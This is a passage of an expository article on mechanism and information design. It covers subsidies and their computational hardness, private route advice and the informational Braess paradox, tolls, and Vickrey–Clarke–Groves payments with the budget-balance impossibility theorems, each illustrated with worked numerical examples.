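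The two designers can achieve different results with fines. In another of Zhang's examples, the target outcome pays each agent 100, but if either one deviates in a particular way, both earn 101. Suppose fines can total at most 1. A designer who sees the actions can make the target stable by fining whoever deviated. A designer who sees only that both earned 101 can't tell whom to fine, and however she divides the fine, at least one agent would still end up with 100.5 or more by deviating. The best equilibrium then has an average payoff of 52 instead of 100.

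### Why larger games are hard

A designer with the full table of costs can easily calculate the price of inducing a given outcome, but finding the best outcome, or the best agents to subsidise, can be much harder.

In one example, a hub agent is linked to each of five outer agents. A link works if the agent at either end makes a repair, and the system works only if every link does. All components start out broken, a repair costs 1, and a system failure costs each agent 1. Nobody repairing is an equilibrium with a total cost of 6. In a second equilibrium the five outer agents repair, at a total cost of 5, and in a third only the hub repairs, at a cost of 1. A subsidy of just over 1 to the hub leaves only the third equilibrium.

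The answer is obvious in this example, but Balcan and colleagues prove that it is hard to find in general. They ask whether, for any given pattern of links, subsidies to at most m agents can bring the price of anarchy down to 1. If some group of m agents touches every link, the designer can subsidise the smallest such group and the answer is yes. If no such group exists, there is an equilibrium in which only subsidised agents repair, at least one link stays broken, and everyone bears the cost of failure, so the answer is no. The question is therefore equivalent to *vertex cover*, an NP-complete problem, and no polynomial-time algorithm can answer it in every case unless P = NP.

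This version limits the number of agents who receive a subsidy. Balcan and colleagues leave open whether bringing the price of anarchy to 1 is equally hard when the limit is on money instead. They do prove hardness with a money budget when the goal is to make the system work in every equilibrium, or to stop agents from avoiding free information about their components. Conditional promises don't remove the difficulty, because the designer must still find the smallest group that covers every link. That group is an equilibrium, so once she has found it she could secure it without paying anything.

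A designer who would accept any of several outcomes has to decide which actions to make unattractive. Each choice affects the cost of the others, because a promise that depends on an action nobody will take costs her nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz published a proof that finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard, but the proof was wrong. *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) gives correct proofs and shows that the problem is hard even with two agents, if an action also counts as dominated when a random mixture of other actions beats it.

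Deng and colleagues also found a practical substitute for the original problem, which limits the payment to each agent instead of the total. With n agents, its solution costs at most n times the original problem's optimum. On 500 random games with two agents and ten actions each, a version of the method came within 1% of the optimum on average. This version took under four minutes with 70 actions per agent, while exhaustive search took almost ten minutes with nine actions per agent.

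In a *supermodular* game, a higher action by one agent makes higher actions more attractive to the others. The two-agent repair game is an example, since a repair is worth more when the other agent repairs too. For supermodular games, a polynomial-time algorithm solves the substitute problem if the acceptable actions form an unbroken range.

### Learning a subsidy from similar games

A government department may oversee many similar projects, such as road repairs in different counties. Balcan and colleagues show that it can choose a subsidy using a sample of past games and apply it to new ones without solving each from scratch. Suppose the games come independently from one unknown distribution, and no repair cost or subsidy exceeds H. For a single subsidy rate paid for every repair, a sample of order

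(n²H²/ε²)·(n + log(1/δ))

games is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rate that does best on the sample then has an expected social cost within ε of the best possible rate. If the designer sets a separate rate for each agent, n² replaces the n inside the brackets.

The bound is polynomial even though a game with n agents has 2ⁿ outcomes. If the others' actions are fixed, an agent's decision about repairing changes at only one subsidy level. The others' actions can be combined in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so across all n agents there are at most n·2ⁿ⁻¹ levels at which the equilibria can change. The number of games needed grows with the logarithm of this count, which is roughly proportional to n. In the repair game, the only positive level at which the equilibria can change is 0.05.

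The remaining factor of n² arises because ε is an error in the total cost, which grows with the number of agents. If the designer accepts a fixed error per agent, the sample needed for a single rate grows only in proportion to n. But finding the best rate for the sample is still computationally hard. The designer does that work once and reuses the answer, which is worthwhile only if future games resemble past ones.

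If the games arrive one at a time and their distribution may change, the designer can adjust the subsidy after each one. Balcan and colleagues give a method whose average regret after T games, compared with the best fixed subsidy in hindsight, is of order √(n/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The method requires repair costs to be random enough that they don't cluster at exact values. Otherwise an adversary could keep placing the critical level just above whatever subsidy the designer chose.

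## Deciding what information to give the agents

A designer who can't tax or subsidise the agents may still know something they don't, such as which road has an accident on it or how many people are travelling today. She can tell them everything, part of it, or nothing. Telling them everything can leave them worse off than telling them nothing.

### Signals and beliefs

Call the unknown fact the *state*, θ, and let μ(θ) be its probability, which everyone knows. A signalling scheme fixes in advance the probability π(m | θ) of sending an agent message m in state θ. An agent who receives m updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

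P(θ | m) = μ(θ)·π(m | θ) / Σ μ(θ′)·π(m | θ′), summing over all states θ′.

A signal is *public* if everyone receives the same message, as with a motorway sign, and *private* if different agents can receive different messages, as with route advice on a phone.

Suppose the messages are recommended routes, and let cᵢ(θ) be the travel time on route i in state θ when everyone follows the advice. Drivers told to take route i will do so if

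Σ μ(θ)·π(i | θ)·[cᵢ(θ) − cⱼ(θ)] ≤ 0 for every alternative route j.

This *obedience constraint* makes the earlier condition precise by requiring route i to be at least as fast as route j on average, given what the advice reveals about the state.

Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025) prove in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* that route recommendations are still all the designer needs when there are many small drivers. She can replace each message in any scheme with the route the driver chooses on receiving it. A driver who is recommended route i then knows only that the original scheme would have sent one of the messages that led to i. Route i was the best choice after each of those messages, so it is still the best choice.

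### Two roads, one of them uncertain

Road B still takes x hours, but road A now takes either half an hour or a full hour, with equal chance, and only the designer knows which.

If she reveals nothing, drivers expect A to take 45 minutes and fill B until it takes 45 minutes too. If she reveals everything, half of them take B when A is fast and all take it when A is slow. Everyone then travels for 30 minutes on some days and an hour on others, which still averages 45 minutes. No other public signal changes this average, because everyone's journey always takes as long as they expect A to take, and those expectations average 45 minutes.

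Private advice can do better. Suppose the designer advises a random 60% of drivers to take B when A is fast, and a random 80% when A is slow.

| What drivers learn | Share on B, A fast | Share on B, A slow | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Everything | 50% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Private advice | 60% | 80% | 0.70 |
| (Full control) | 25% | 50% | 0.594 |

A driver told to take B puts the chance that A is fast at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 3/7. She expects B to take (3/7)·0.6 + (4/7)·0.8 = 0.714 hours, and A to take (3/7)·0.5 + (4/7)·1 = 0.786 hours, so she obeys.

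A driver told to take A puts the chance that A is fast at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 2/3. She expects A to take (2/3)·0.5 + (1/3)·1 = 0.667 hours and B to take (2/3)·0.6 + (1/3)·0.8 = 0.667 hours. The expected times are equal, so she has nothing to gain by switching and also obeys.

The advice works because drivers sent to A infer that A is more likely to be fast. A fifth of the drivers therefore stay on A even when it is slow, whereas all of them would leave if they knew. The designer can't do much better than this. The best scheme that drivers will obey sends about 57% of them to B when A is fast and 82% when it is slow, for an average travel time of 0.698 hours. If she used advice to try to implement the full-control routing, drivers told to take A would expect 42 minutes there and 21 minutes on B, and they would switch.

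### When advice can reach the optimum

Ambrogio and colleagues work out when private advice is as good as full control. They assume one origin and destination, travel times that rise linearly with traffic, a network in which the traffic on each road determines the traffic on each route, and a best routing that uses every route in every state. Under the best routing, the difference in travel time between two routes is then half the difference when both are empty. So a driver will follow advice to take route i only if it makes her believe that i, when empty, is at least as fast as the alternatives. In the example above, an empty B takes no time, so no advice can make A look faster.

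In one of their own examples, road 1 takes 2 hours when empty and road 2 takes 1.2 or 2.4 hours with equal chance. Each road takes an extra hour if everyone uses it. Drivers average 2.4 hours whether they are told everything about road 2 or nothing. The best routing sends 60% of drivers to road 1 when road 2 is slow and 30% when it is fast, for an average of 2.35 hours. A driver told to take road 1 raises her estimate of road 2's empty time from 1.8 hours to 2, just enough for her to obey.

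For two roads taking fᵢ/αᵢ + θᵢ hours, where fᵢ is the share of traffic on road i, the exact condition is

σ² ≥ max{Δ·(2/α₂ − Δ), −Δ·(2/α₁ + Δ)},

where Δ is the average of θ₁ − θ₂ and σ² is its variance. In the example both sides equal 0.36. If road 2's time varied less, the optimum would be out of reach, so the drivers' uncertainty is what gives the designer her influence. If the two roads are equally fast on average when empty, the right-hand side is zero and advice can always reach the optimum.

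With three or more parallel roads, equal average delays are no longer enough to make the optimum achievable. Suppose the weather adds h to road 1's time and 1.5h to road 2's but doesn't affect road 3, where h is positive in bad weather and negative in good weather. The best routing sends more drivers to road 1 when h is low. A driver told to take road 1 therefore infers that the weather is probably good, which would make road 2 faster still, so she takes road 2 instead. The optimum is achievable again if the roads' delays are uncorrelated as well as equal on average. Networks whose roads are not simply parallel need a further condition, for example that a delay on one route never reduces the best amount of traffic on another.

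The gain can be much larger when there are few agents. Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, describe two agents who each choose one of three resources, which we can think of as servers. A coin toss decides which of the first two servers is good and which is bad. The good server costs a lone user nothing and two users 1 each, while the bad one costs 2. The third server always costs just under 1.2.

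| What the agents learn | What they do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One takes each of the first two servers | 2 |
| Everything | Both take the good server | 2 |
| A public tip that is right 80% of the time | One follows the tip, the other takes the third server | 1.6 |
| One agent learns the truth | That agent takes the good server, the other takes the third | 1.2 |

The public tip has to be unreliable. If it were right more often, the second agent would also follow it and both would end up on the same server. Telling only one agent the truth avoids this, because the other doesn't know which server the first will choose.

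Zhou and colleagues cite a result by Nachbar and Xu that the price of anarchy limits what such schemes can gain. The limit applies to the gain over full disclosure, because no scheme can beat the optimum in any state. If selfish routing wastes only half a percent of travel time, as in the Sioux Falls model at median traffic, a city that already broadcasts road conditions can gain almost nothing by sharing them more selectively. The gain can be far larger compared with giving drivers no information, for instance when the information keeps them off a closed bridge.

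### When the truth does harm

In the examples so far, full disclosure was no better than silence, but it can also be worse. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case with two roads. Each road takes x² hours, where x is the share of drivers on it, and one of the two has an additional one-hour delay. Drivers who don't know which road has the delay split evenly, so each spends 15 minutes in traffic and an average of 30 minutes in the delay, or 45 minutes in total. If they know, they all take the clear road, which then takes an hour.

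The harm can also come from one agent leaving another to pay the bill. In an example by Balcan and colleagues, two commuters can share a bus that costs 5 in total. Commuter 1 could instead travel alone for 4. Commuter 2 has a bike and a car, one of which costs 2 today and the other 6, but he doesn't know which. Each therefore has an expected cost of 4. Sharing the bus is an equilibrium in which each pays 2.5, for a total of 5. (There is also a worse one, in which they travel separately at an expected total of 8.)

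Once the costs are public, commuter 2 takes whichever option costs 2. Commuter 1 would then have to pay the full 5 for the bus herself, so she travels separately for 4, and the total rises to 6. The *value of information* to an agent is the agent's cost before the information is revealed minus the agent's cost afterwards. Here it is 0.5 for commuter 2 and −1.5 for commuter 1, who would rather that neither of them knew. In the repair game, too, owners may prefer not to inspect their own components when everyone would see the result.

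A subsidy prevents the loss. Balcan and colleagues take just over 3 off the cost of the bus, so that commuter 2 prefers it even if he rides alone, but just over 1 is enough. With that smaller subsidy, the bus costs a lone rider less than 4, so commuter 1 always takes it, and commuter 2 can join her for slightly less than 2. If the designer can pay commuter 2 directly, a payment of 0.5 makes sharing the bus an equilibrium again, because he gains only 0.5 by leaving. Keeping the costs secret would be free, but it works only as long as commuter 2 can't find them out.

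Drivers can also suffer from learning about a new route. On the Braess network, everyone travels for 90 minutes if nobody knows about the shortcut. If a share s of the drivers find out about it and take it, their journey lasts 60 + 60s minutes, while the others' lasts 90 + 30s. Each driver is better off knowing than not knowing, whatever the others know. But once more than half of them know, even the informed drivers take longer than they did when nobody knew.

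Drivers who learn of additional roads can end up with longer journeys, and Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, identify the networks on which this can happen. It cannot happen if the network is a chain of parts and, within each part, every route has at least one road that no other route uses. On every other network, it happens for some travel-time functions. The networks where it cannot happen are some, but not all, of the *series-parallel* networks, which can be built from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side.

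The problem can affect engineered agents as well as human drivers. Ferguson (2024), in *On the Role of Information in the Control of Multi-Agent Systems*, finds that revealing information can worsen engineered agents' performance.

### When full disclosure is the best public signal

Griesbach and colleagues consider many small drivers with the same origin and destination, travel times of the form ax + b, and a state that affects only b. They prove that fully disclosing the state is the best public signal for every such set of travel times and every prior belief if and only if the network is series-parallel.

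A public signal replaces the drivers' original belief with one of several possible beliefs that average out to the original. On a series-parallel network, the equilibrium cost is a concave function of the belief, so spreading the belief out never raises the average cost. Full disclosure spreads it as far as possible and therefore gives the lowest average cost. On other networks, the function can be convex over some range of beliefs, and revealing information can then raise the average cost.

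*Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) proves the same characterisation when drivers know the roads but not how many people are travelling. As before, there is one origin and one destination, travel times have the form ax + b, and signals are public. In the paper's example, one road takes x hours and the other always takes 50 minutes. Either everyone travels or only half do, with equal probability.

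More people travel on busy days, so someone who is travelling today should suspect that it is a busy day. She puts the chance at 2/3. If all travellers take the first road, she expects it to take (2/3)·60 + (1/3)·30 = 50 minutes, so she is willing to take it too, and everybody does. Travel time then averages 0.625 hours per member of the population, counting those who stay at home as zero. If the designer announces each day's demand, a sixth of the drivers move to the other road on busy days and the average falls to 0.542 hours.

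These guarantees fail easily. Full disclosure can fail even on two parallel roads if travel times are not linear in traffic, as in the example with x² and a one-hour delay. It can also fail there if the state changes how quickly a road slows down with traffic, or if some drivers can use only one of the roads. Griesbach and colleagues (2022) give an example with drivers limited to one road, in which disclosure raises the average from 0.875 to 1. Even when full disclosure is the best *public* signal, private advice can do better, as it does on the two roads with an uncertain A.

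In practice, full disclosure may be safer than the theorem suggests. The 2023 paper computed optimal public signals for models of real road networks and found that full disclosure was usually optimal, even though none of these networks was series-parallel.

### Adding a toll

A designer who can charge tolls as well has no reason to fear disclosure. Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Avoiding Unintended Consequences*, study truthful public signals on parallel roads with polynomial travel times. Without tolls, a signal can help or hurt. They bound the change in expected total travel time, in either direction, by

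Θ·‖E[α] − α_min‖.

Here α lists all the coefficients of the travel-time functions, and the second factor is the distance between their average values and their lowest possible values, which measures how uncertain the drivers are. The first factor is

Θ = D + (ρ − b)·(E + D − 1)/(2a),

where D is the number of terms in each function, E is the number of roads, a and b are the smallest possible linear and constant coefficients, and ρ is the highest possible marginal cost at full traffic. The bound shows what matters, but it is very loose. For Ambrogio and colleagues' two roads it allows a change of about 4 hours. The average journey there takes 2.4 hours, and full disclosure doesn't change it at all.

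Ferguson and colleagues prove a more useful result for the case with tolls. If the designer sets the marginal-cost toll for the average travel times that drivers expect after each announcement, no truthful signal increases expected travel time. With these tolls, drivers follow the best routing given what they have heard. If they instead kept the routing that was best before the announcement, the average travel time over all possible announcements would be the same as if the designer had said nothing. The best routing for each announcement can't be worse on average.

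On the two roads with a one-hour delay, the results in minutes are as follows.

| | No toll | Best toll |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't know which road has the delay | 45 | 45 |
| Drivers know | 60 | 40 |

The best toll is worth 40 minutes and applies to the clear road, which two thirds of the drivers then take. With this toll the announcement saves drivers 5 minutes, whereas without one it makes them lose 15. A fixed toll chosen before the state is known would not help, because the designer would not know which road to put it on. A toll of 2x² on each road would work without adjustment, since it rises with the traffic on that road. Ferguson and colleagues find the same reversal in a simulation with two roads and random coefficients, where a more precise announcement does more harm without tolls and more good with them.

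On the roads with an uncertain A, most of the improvement comes from the toll. A toll of x on B lowers the average travel time from 0.75 to 0.609 hours even if drivers know nothing about A, and adding full disclosure lowers it to the optimum of 0.594. Without a toll, the best private advice lowers it only to 0.698. If some drivers ignore the toll, however, announcing that a road is clear can again send too many people there.

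### Computing a good scheme

For two roads and two states, the best advice can be found with a few lines of algebra, but in larger problems finding it can be intractable. Griesbach and colleagues report a theorem by Bhaskar and others for the model with uncertain fixed delays and travel times of the form ax + b. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a public scheme whose total travel time is within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best scheme's. Telling everyone the state already guarantees a factor of 4/3, because the price of anarchy in each state is at most 4/3. Under the same assumption, then, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than full disclosure.

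The proof uses networks of arbitrary shape and about as many states as roads. Griesbach and colleagues show that the hard part is working out which roads drivers will use after each signal. Given a list of the possible sets of roads, a linear program finds the best scheme. The list can be exponentially long even with two states, but in a simplified model of Sioux Falls it had at most a few dozen entries.

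Zhou and colleagues find the best public and private schemes in polynomial time when there are a few large agents, each agent chooses one resource, and the number of resources is fixed. Their result for public schemes assumes that agents settle on the best available equilibrium. When the number of resources is not fixed, getting arbitrarily close to the best public scheme is NP-hard, whichever equilibrium the agents choose. For private schemes, they prove only that a key step of the natural algorithm is NP-hard, so it remains open whether another method is fast.

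None of these results depends on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in the number of variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026, when each released a faster algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions and includes a computer-checked proof. Claims that a signalling problem is hard because of the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, though the problem may still be hard for other reasons. The NP-hardness results stand because the new algorithms don't run in polynomial time. The algorithms also don't help a designer in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer.

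### Why agents would believe the advice

All of these schemes rely on the designer keeping to the rule she announced, but she will be tempted to break it. On the roads with an uncertain A, once she knows A's time she would like to send only 25% or 50% of drivers to B instead of 60% or 80%. If drivers trusted her, the average travel time would fall to 0.594 hours. But those sent to A would spend twice as long on the road as those sent to B, and once they noticed, they would stop following her advice. Publishing the travel times on both roads afterwards would let drivers check whether she kept to the rule. If she did, those sent to A should find that, averaged over many days, B would have taken them just as long.

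A designer who isn't sure that drivers trust her or understand the rule can make obeying more attractive. If she sends 62% and 84% of drivers to B, a driver sent to A saves about two minutes by obeying, but the average journey rises from 0.70 hours to 0.72.

A more serious problem, which public signals don't have, is that drivers can compare messages. Two drivers who pool what they know have the same information, so if they received different advice, they will usually agree that one of them should ignore it. Under the 60% and 80% rule, a driver sent to A who learns that a friend was sent to B lowers her estimate of the chance that A is fast from 2/3 to 3/5. She now expects 42 minutes on A and just under 41 on B, so she switches. A group of 50 drivers could work out A's state correctly about 94% of the time by counting how many of them were sent to B. If everyone had such a count, the result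 would be close to full disclosure, and the average would return to about 0.75 hours.

A rival information provider has a similar effect. If everyone else follows the designer's advice, a driver whose app reveals A's true time takes A when it is fast and B when it is slow, and averages 39 minutes instead of 42. But if a tenth of the drivers use the app, those the designer sends to A would expect A to take 40 minutes and B to take 38, so she would have to change her advice.

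Suppose the designer gives up and the app is the only source of information. With a share s of drivers using it, up to one half, the average journey takes

0.75 − s/8 + s²/4 hours.

This is lowest at s = 1/4, where it is 0.734. App users have shorter journeys than other drivers until half the drivers have the app, so people have a reason to keep joining until the benefit is gone. The provider could preserve the benefit by limiting the number of users, but a company competing for customers is unlikely to want to. Ambrogio and colleagues leave competition between providers to future work.

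## Asking agents for private information, and what no payment rule can achieve

Often the agents know something the designer doesn't. Suppose three towns are considering a shared bridge. Each town knows how much it would gain or lose after paying its share of the cost, and the designer wants the bridge built only if the total is positive. If she just asks, a town in favour will exaggerate its gain and a town against will exaggerate its loss. She needs payments that make it in each town's interest to report truthfully.

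The theory usually assumes that an agent's payoff is the value she places on the decision plus any money she receives. Because agents report values in money, the designer doesn't have to estimate their price sensitivity separately. A driver in a hurry reports a higher value for a fast journey.

### The revelation principle

The designer could also hold an auction or a negotiation in which nobody has to state her value. The *revelation principle* implies that this can't achieve anything that honest reporting can't. For any equilibrium of any procedure, the designer can instead ask agents to report their values in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium given her reported value, and carry out the result. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that an agent who could gain by lying in her report could have gained in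 the original procedure by acting as if her value were different, so the original behavior would not have been an equilibrium. To show that no procedure can achieve a goal, it is therefore enough to show that no rule with honest reporting can.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the standard solution between 1961 and 1973. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, gives a short derivation. Let vᵢ(d) be agent i's true value for decision d and wᵢ(d) the value she reports. The designer chooses the decision d* with the highest total reported value and pays agent i

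tᵢ = Σ wⱼ(d*) + hᵢ, summing over every agent j except i,

where hᵢ can depend on the others' reports but not on i's own. A negative tᵢ is a charge. Agent i's payoff is then

vᵢ(d*) + Σ wⱼ(d*) + hᵢ.

Agent i can't influence hᵢ, so she wants the decision that maximises her own true value plus the others' reported values. The designer chooses that decision if she reports honestly. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best whatever the others report.

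In the most common version, hᵢ is minus the highest total value the others could get if agent i's report were ignored. An agent then pays only if her report changes the decision, and she pays the total value the others lose from that change. Like the marginal-cost toll, this rule charges her for her externality.

Suppose the bridge would give town 1 a net loss of 3, town 2 a net gain of 1, and town 3 a net gain of 4. The total net gain is 2, so the bridge goes ahead.

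| Town | Value | Total for the other two | Pays | Result of a lie that stops the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5 | 0 | Avoids a loss of 3 but pays 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Forgoes a gain of 1 and pays 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 2 | Forgoes a gain of 4 to save 2 |

Town 3 pays 2 because the other two towns would together be better off by 2 without the bridge. Its report decides only whether it gets the bridge at that price, and any report above 2 gets it. If the bridge were worth only 1 to Town 3, it would not want to pay 2, and an honest report of 1 would prevent the bridge from being built.

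The designer has a surplus of 2. If she sets every hᵢ to zero instead, town 1 receives 5, town 2 receives 1 and town 3 pays 2, so she has a deficit of 4. In general, this version costs her n − 1 times the total value of the decision.

She can't return the surplus in equal shares, because town 2 would then gain by lying. If every town reported honestly, each would get a refund of 0.67. But if town 2 reported a loss of 0.9 instead of its gain of 1, the bridge would still be built, town 3 would pay 3.9, and each town would get back 1.3.

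If the surplus goes to somebody outside the three towns, the towns together keep none of their gain from the bridge. Town 1 ends up 3 worse off than with no bridge, so it would veto the procedure if it could.

### Why the budget doesn't balance

The theorem usually credited to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont says that no rule can do all of the following if agents may have any values for the possible decisions and payoffs are linear in money:

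- always choose a decision with the highest total value
- make honest reporting a dominant strategy
- have payments that always sum to zero.

The first step is to show that the payments above are the only candidates. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) proves that every rule with the first two properties uses payments of the form tᵢ. Holmström shows that this remains true if the designer can rule out some valuations in advance, as long as the remaining set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible valuations is also possible.

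The second step is to show that no choice of the hᵢ balances the budget. Suppose each of the three towns could gain 1 or lose 3, or have any value in between. Consider only the eight combinations in which each town has one of the two extreme values. The bridge is then worth building only if all three gain. Let S be the total value of the efficient decision, which is 3 in that case and 0 in the other seven. The designer pays out

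2S + h₁ + h₂ + h₃.

If we add the payouts for combinations with an even number of losing towns and subtract those with an odd number, every hᵢ cancels. This is because hᵢ does not depend on town i's report, so it appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign. The result is 2 × 3 = 6, but it would have to be zero if the budget balanced every time.

According to *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism* (Walker, 1980), in a broad class of problems, any rule that agents can't manipulate gives non-optimal outcomes "virtually everywhere", not just for a few combinations of preferences.

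The budget can balance in special cases. The total value S has to split into terms that each leave out at least one agent's report, so that this agent can pay the term without being able to influence it. Suppose three agents choose a quantity K of some public good, and agent i values it at θᵢK − K²/2. The best K is the average of the θᵢ, and

S = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)²/6.

Every term in the expansion involves at most two agents, so a third agent can pay it. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, credit this case to Groves and Loeb. They also prove that the budget cannot balance with only two agents if each agent's report always affects the quantity. Even with three or more agents, it cannot balance if the values are K − θᵢK². They conjecture that Groves and Loeb's quadratic case is the only non-trivial exception.

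### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that if agents can refuse to take part, no payment rule can guarantee both an efficient outcome and a balanced budget. This holds even if honesty only has to be each agent's best choice on average when the others are honest too, rather than whatever the others report.

In their model, a seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. The seller's cost c of giving it up and the buyer's value v are independent, and each is private. Both traders care only about their expected gain, in money terms. Every cost in some interval is possible for the seller and every value in some interval is possible for the buyer, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap. Then no procedure, however complicated, has an equilibrium in which

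- the object changes hands exactly when v exceeds c
- no trader, knowing her own value or cost, expects to lose by taking part
- no outside money comes in.

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are both uniform between 0 and 1. Value exceeds cost half the time, and by 1/3 on average when it does, so full efficiency yields expected gains of 1/6. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, the buyer pays c and the seller receives v, so the designer loses v − c on every trade, and her expected loss is also 1/6.

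No other payments would need a smaller subsidy. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v. A buyer who values it slightly more, at v + ε, could report v and expect the same gain plus ε·v, so she must expect at least that much from reporting honestly. A buyer with value 0 must not expect a loss, so, adding up these increases, a buyer with value v must expect a gain of at least v²/2. Averaged over all buyers, that is 1/6. By the same argument, a seller with cost c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The traders must therefore expect 1/3 between them, but trade creates only 1/6, so somebody else has to provide the other 1/6.

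For other distributions, the smallest subsidy is

∫ F(t)·[1 − G(t)] dt, from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest cost,

where F(t) is the probability that the seller's cost is below t and G(t) the probability that the buyer's value is.

Without a subsidy, the average difference between v and c in completed trades must be at least 1/2. The best rule meets this condition by allowing trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The difference has density 1 − x at each x between 0 and 1, so the expected gains are

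∫ x(1 − x) dx from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

That is 84% of the full 1/6. About 44% of worthwhile trades don't happen, but they are the least valuable ones.

A simple bargaining game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for (2/3)c + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers (2/3)v + 1/12. With c = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

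The theorem depends on its assumptions. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to efficient trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops the assumption that payoffs are linear in money and constructs an efficient rule that sometimes allocates the good by lottery.

### Paying expected externalities

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a payment rule that achieves both full efficiency and a balanced budget, and Kenneth Arrow developed a closely related one. The designer pays each agent the average effect of her report on the others, given what everyone believes about them, instead of the actual effect. This payment depends only on her own report, so the others can fund it without changing their incentives.

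*Incentive-based Decentralization* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1987) applies the idea to two firms on a river. The upstream firm can treat its waste at a cost c between 0 and 1. The downstream firm suffers damage r between 1 and 2, which treatment would halve. Each firm knows only its own figure, and all figures in these ranges are equally likely. The downstream firm reports r and pays r/2 if the upstream firm treats its waste, so the upstream firm does so exactly when c is below r/2. With this payment alone, the downstream firm would be tempted to understate its damage. The upstream firm therefore pays it r²/8, which equals the upstream firm's average gain from being offered r/2. The downstream firm then does best by reporting honestly, and because the firms pay only each other, no money is left over.

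The price is that some agents lose by taking part. In the trading example, the buyer could pay the seller

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

whether or not the object changes hands. Trade is then fully efficient, but buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with costs above about 0.59 expect to lose. Changing the 1/4 would help one side at the expense of the other. The scheme can still work if both sign up before they learn v and c, because at that point each expects to gain 1/12.

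Honesty is also no longer a dominant strategy. Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that agents don't mind risk and start with the same beliefs, which the designer has to know. They note that the method can fail when an agent's private information directly affects somebody else's payoff. If only a polluter knows how harmful today's emissions are, and nobody can check, no payment will make its report depend on the harm. They note that it can also fail when the agents' private information is correlated, because an agent may then know more about her expected externality than the designer does.

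### Accepting some waste

The remaining options sacrifice either some efficiency or some money. The table compares them in the trading example.

| Rule | When trade happens | Expected gains | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | v > c | 0.167 | Subsidy of 0.167 |
| Expected externality | v > c | 0.167 | Some traders expect to lose |
| Average of two named prices | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 0.141 | 16% of the gains |
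| Fixed price of 1/2 | v ≥ 1/2 ≥ c | 0.125 | 25% of the gains |
| Profit-seeking broker | v ≥ c + 1/2 | 0.083 | 50% of the gains |

The fixed price may be the most practical. Traders only have to say yes or no, and an honest answer is best whatever the other trader does. The average of two prices does better only if both traders know the probabilities and work out the equilibrium. The broker keeps half of the gains that remain, so a designer who relies on a private intermediary should expect too little trade.

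Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, find that adding traders makes some trading procedures more efficient, but two neighbours in a dispute can't add traders. For bargaining between two parties with uniformly distributed private gains and losses, McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, show that the most efficient feasible rule is biased toward leaving things as they are.

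The designer can instead keep the decision efficient and let money leave the group. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) point out in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* that such payments reduce the agents' payoffs. In the bridge example, a majority vote would have done better, since two towns are in favour and nobody would have had to pay 2. But a vote ignores how much each town stands to gain or lose, so it would approve the bridge even if town 1 stood to lose 6.

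In a large population, the designer can question just a random sample and charge everyone else to fund the payments to it. People outside the sample can't influence what they pay, so the charge doesn't distort incentives, but the sample may be unrepresentative. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, count all the money paid to the sample as waste and show that the best sample size then grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In one of their calculations, individual values have a standard deviation of 1. The designer doesn't know the population's average value, which is as likely to be negative as positive and has a standard deviation of 0.1. For a population of a million, the best sample is 238 people, and it secures about three quarters of what knowing everyone's values would be worth.

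### Collusion and false identities

Honesty is a dominant strategy for each agent acting alone, but groups can still gain by lying. *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) gives an example in which three agents value a project at −3, 1 and 1, so it should not go ahead. If agents 2 and 3 each report 3 instead of 1, the project goes ahead. Neither of them pays anything, because for each one, the other two agents' reports sum to zero, which is enough for the project to go ahead without her report.

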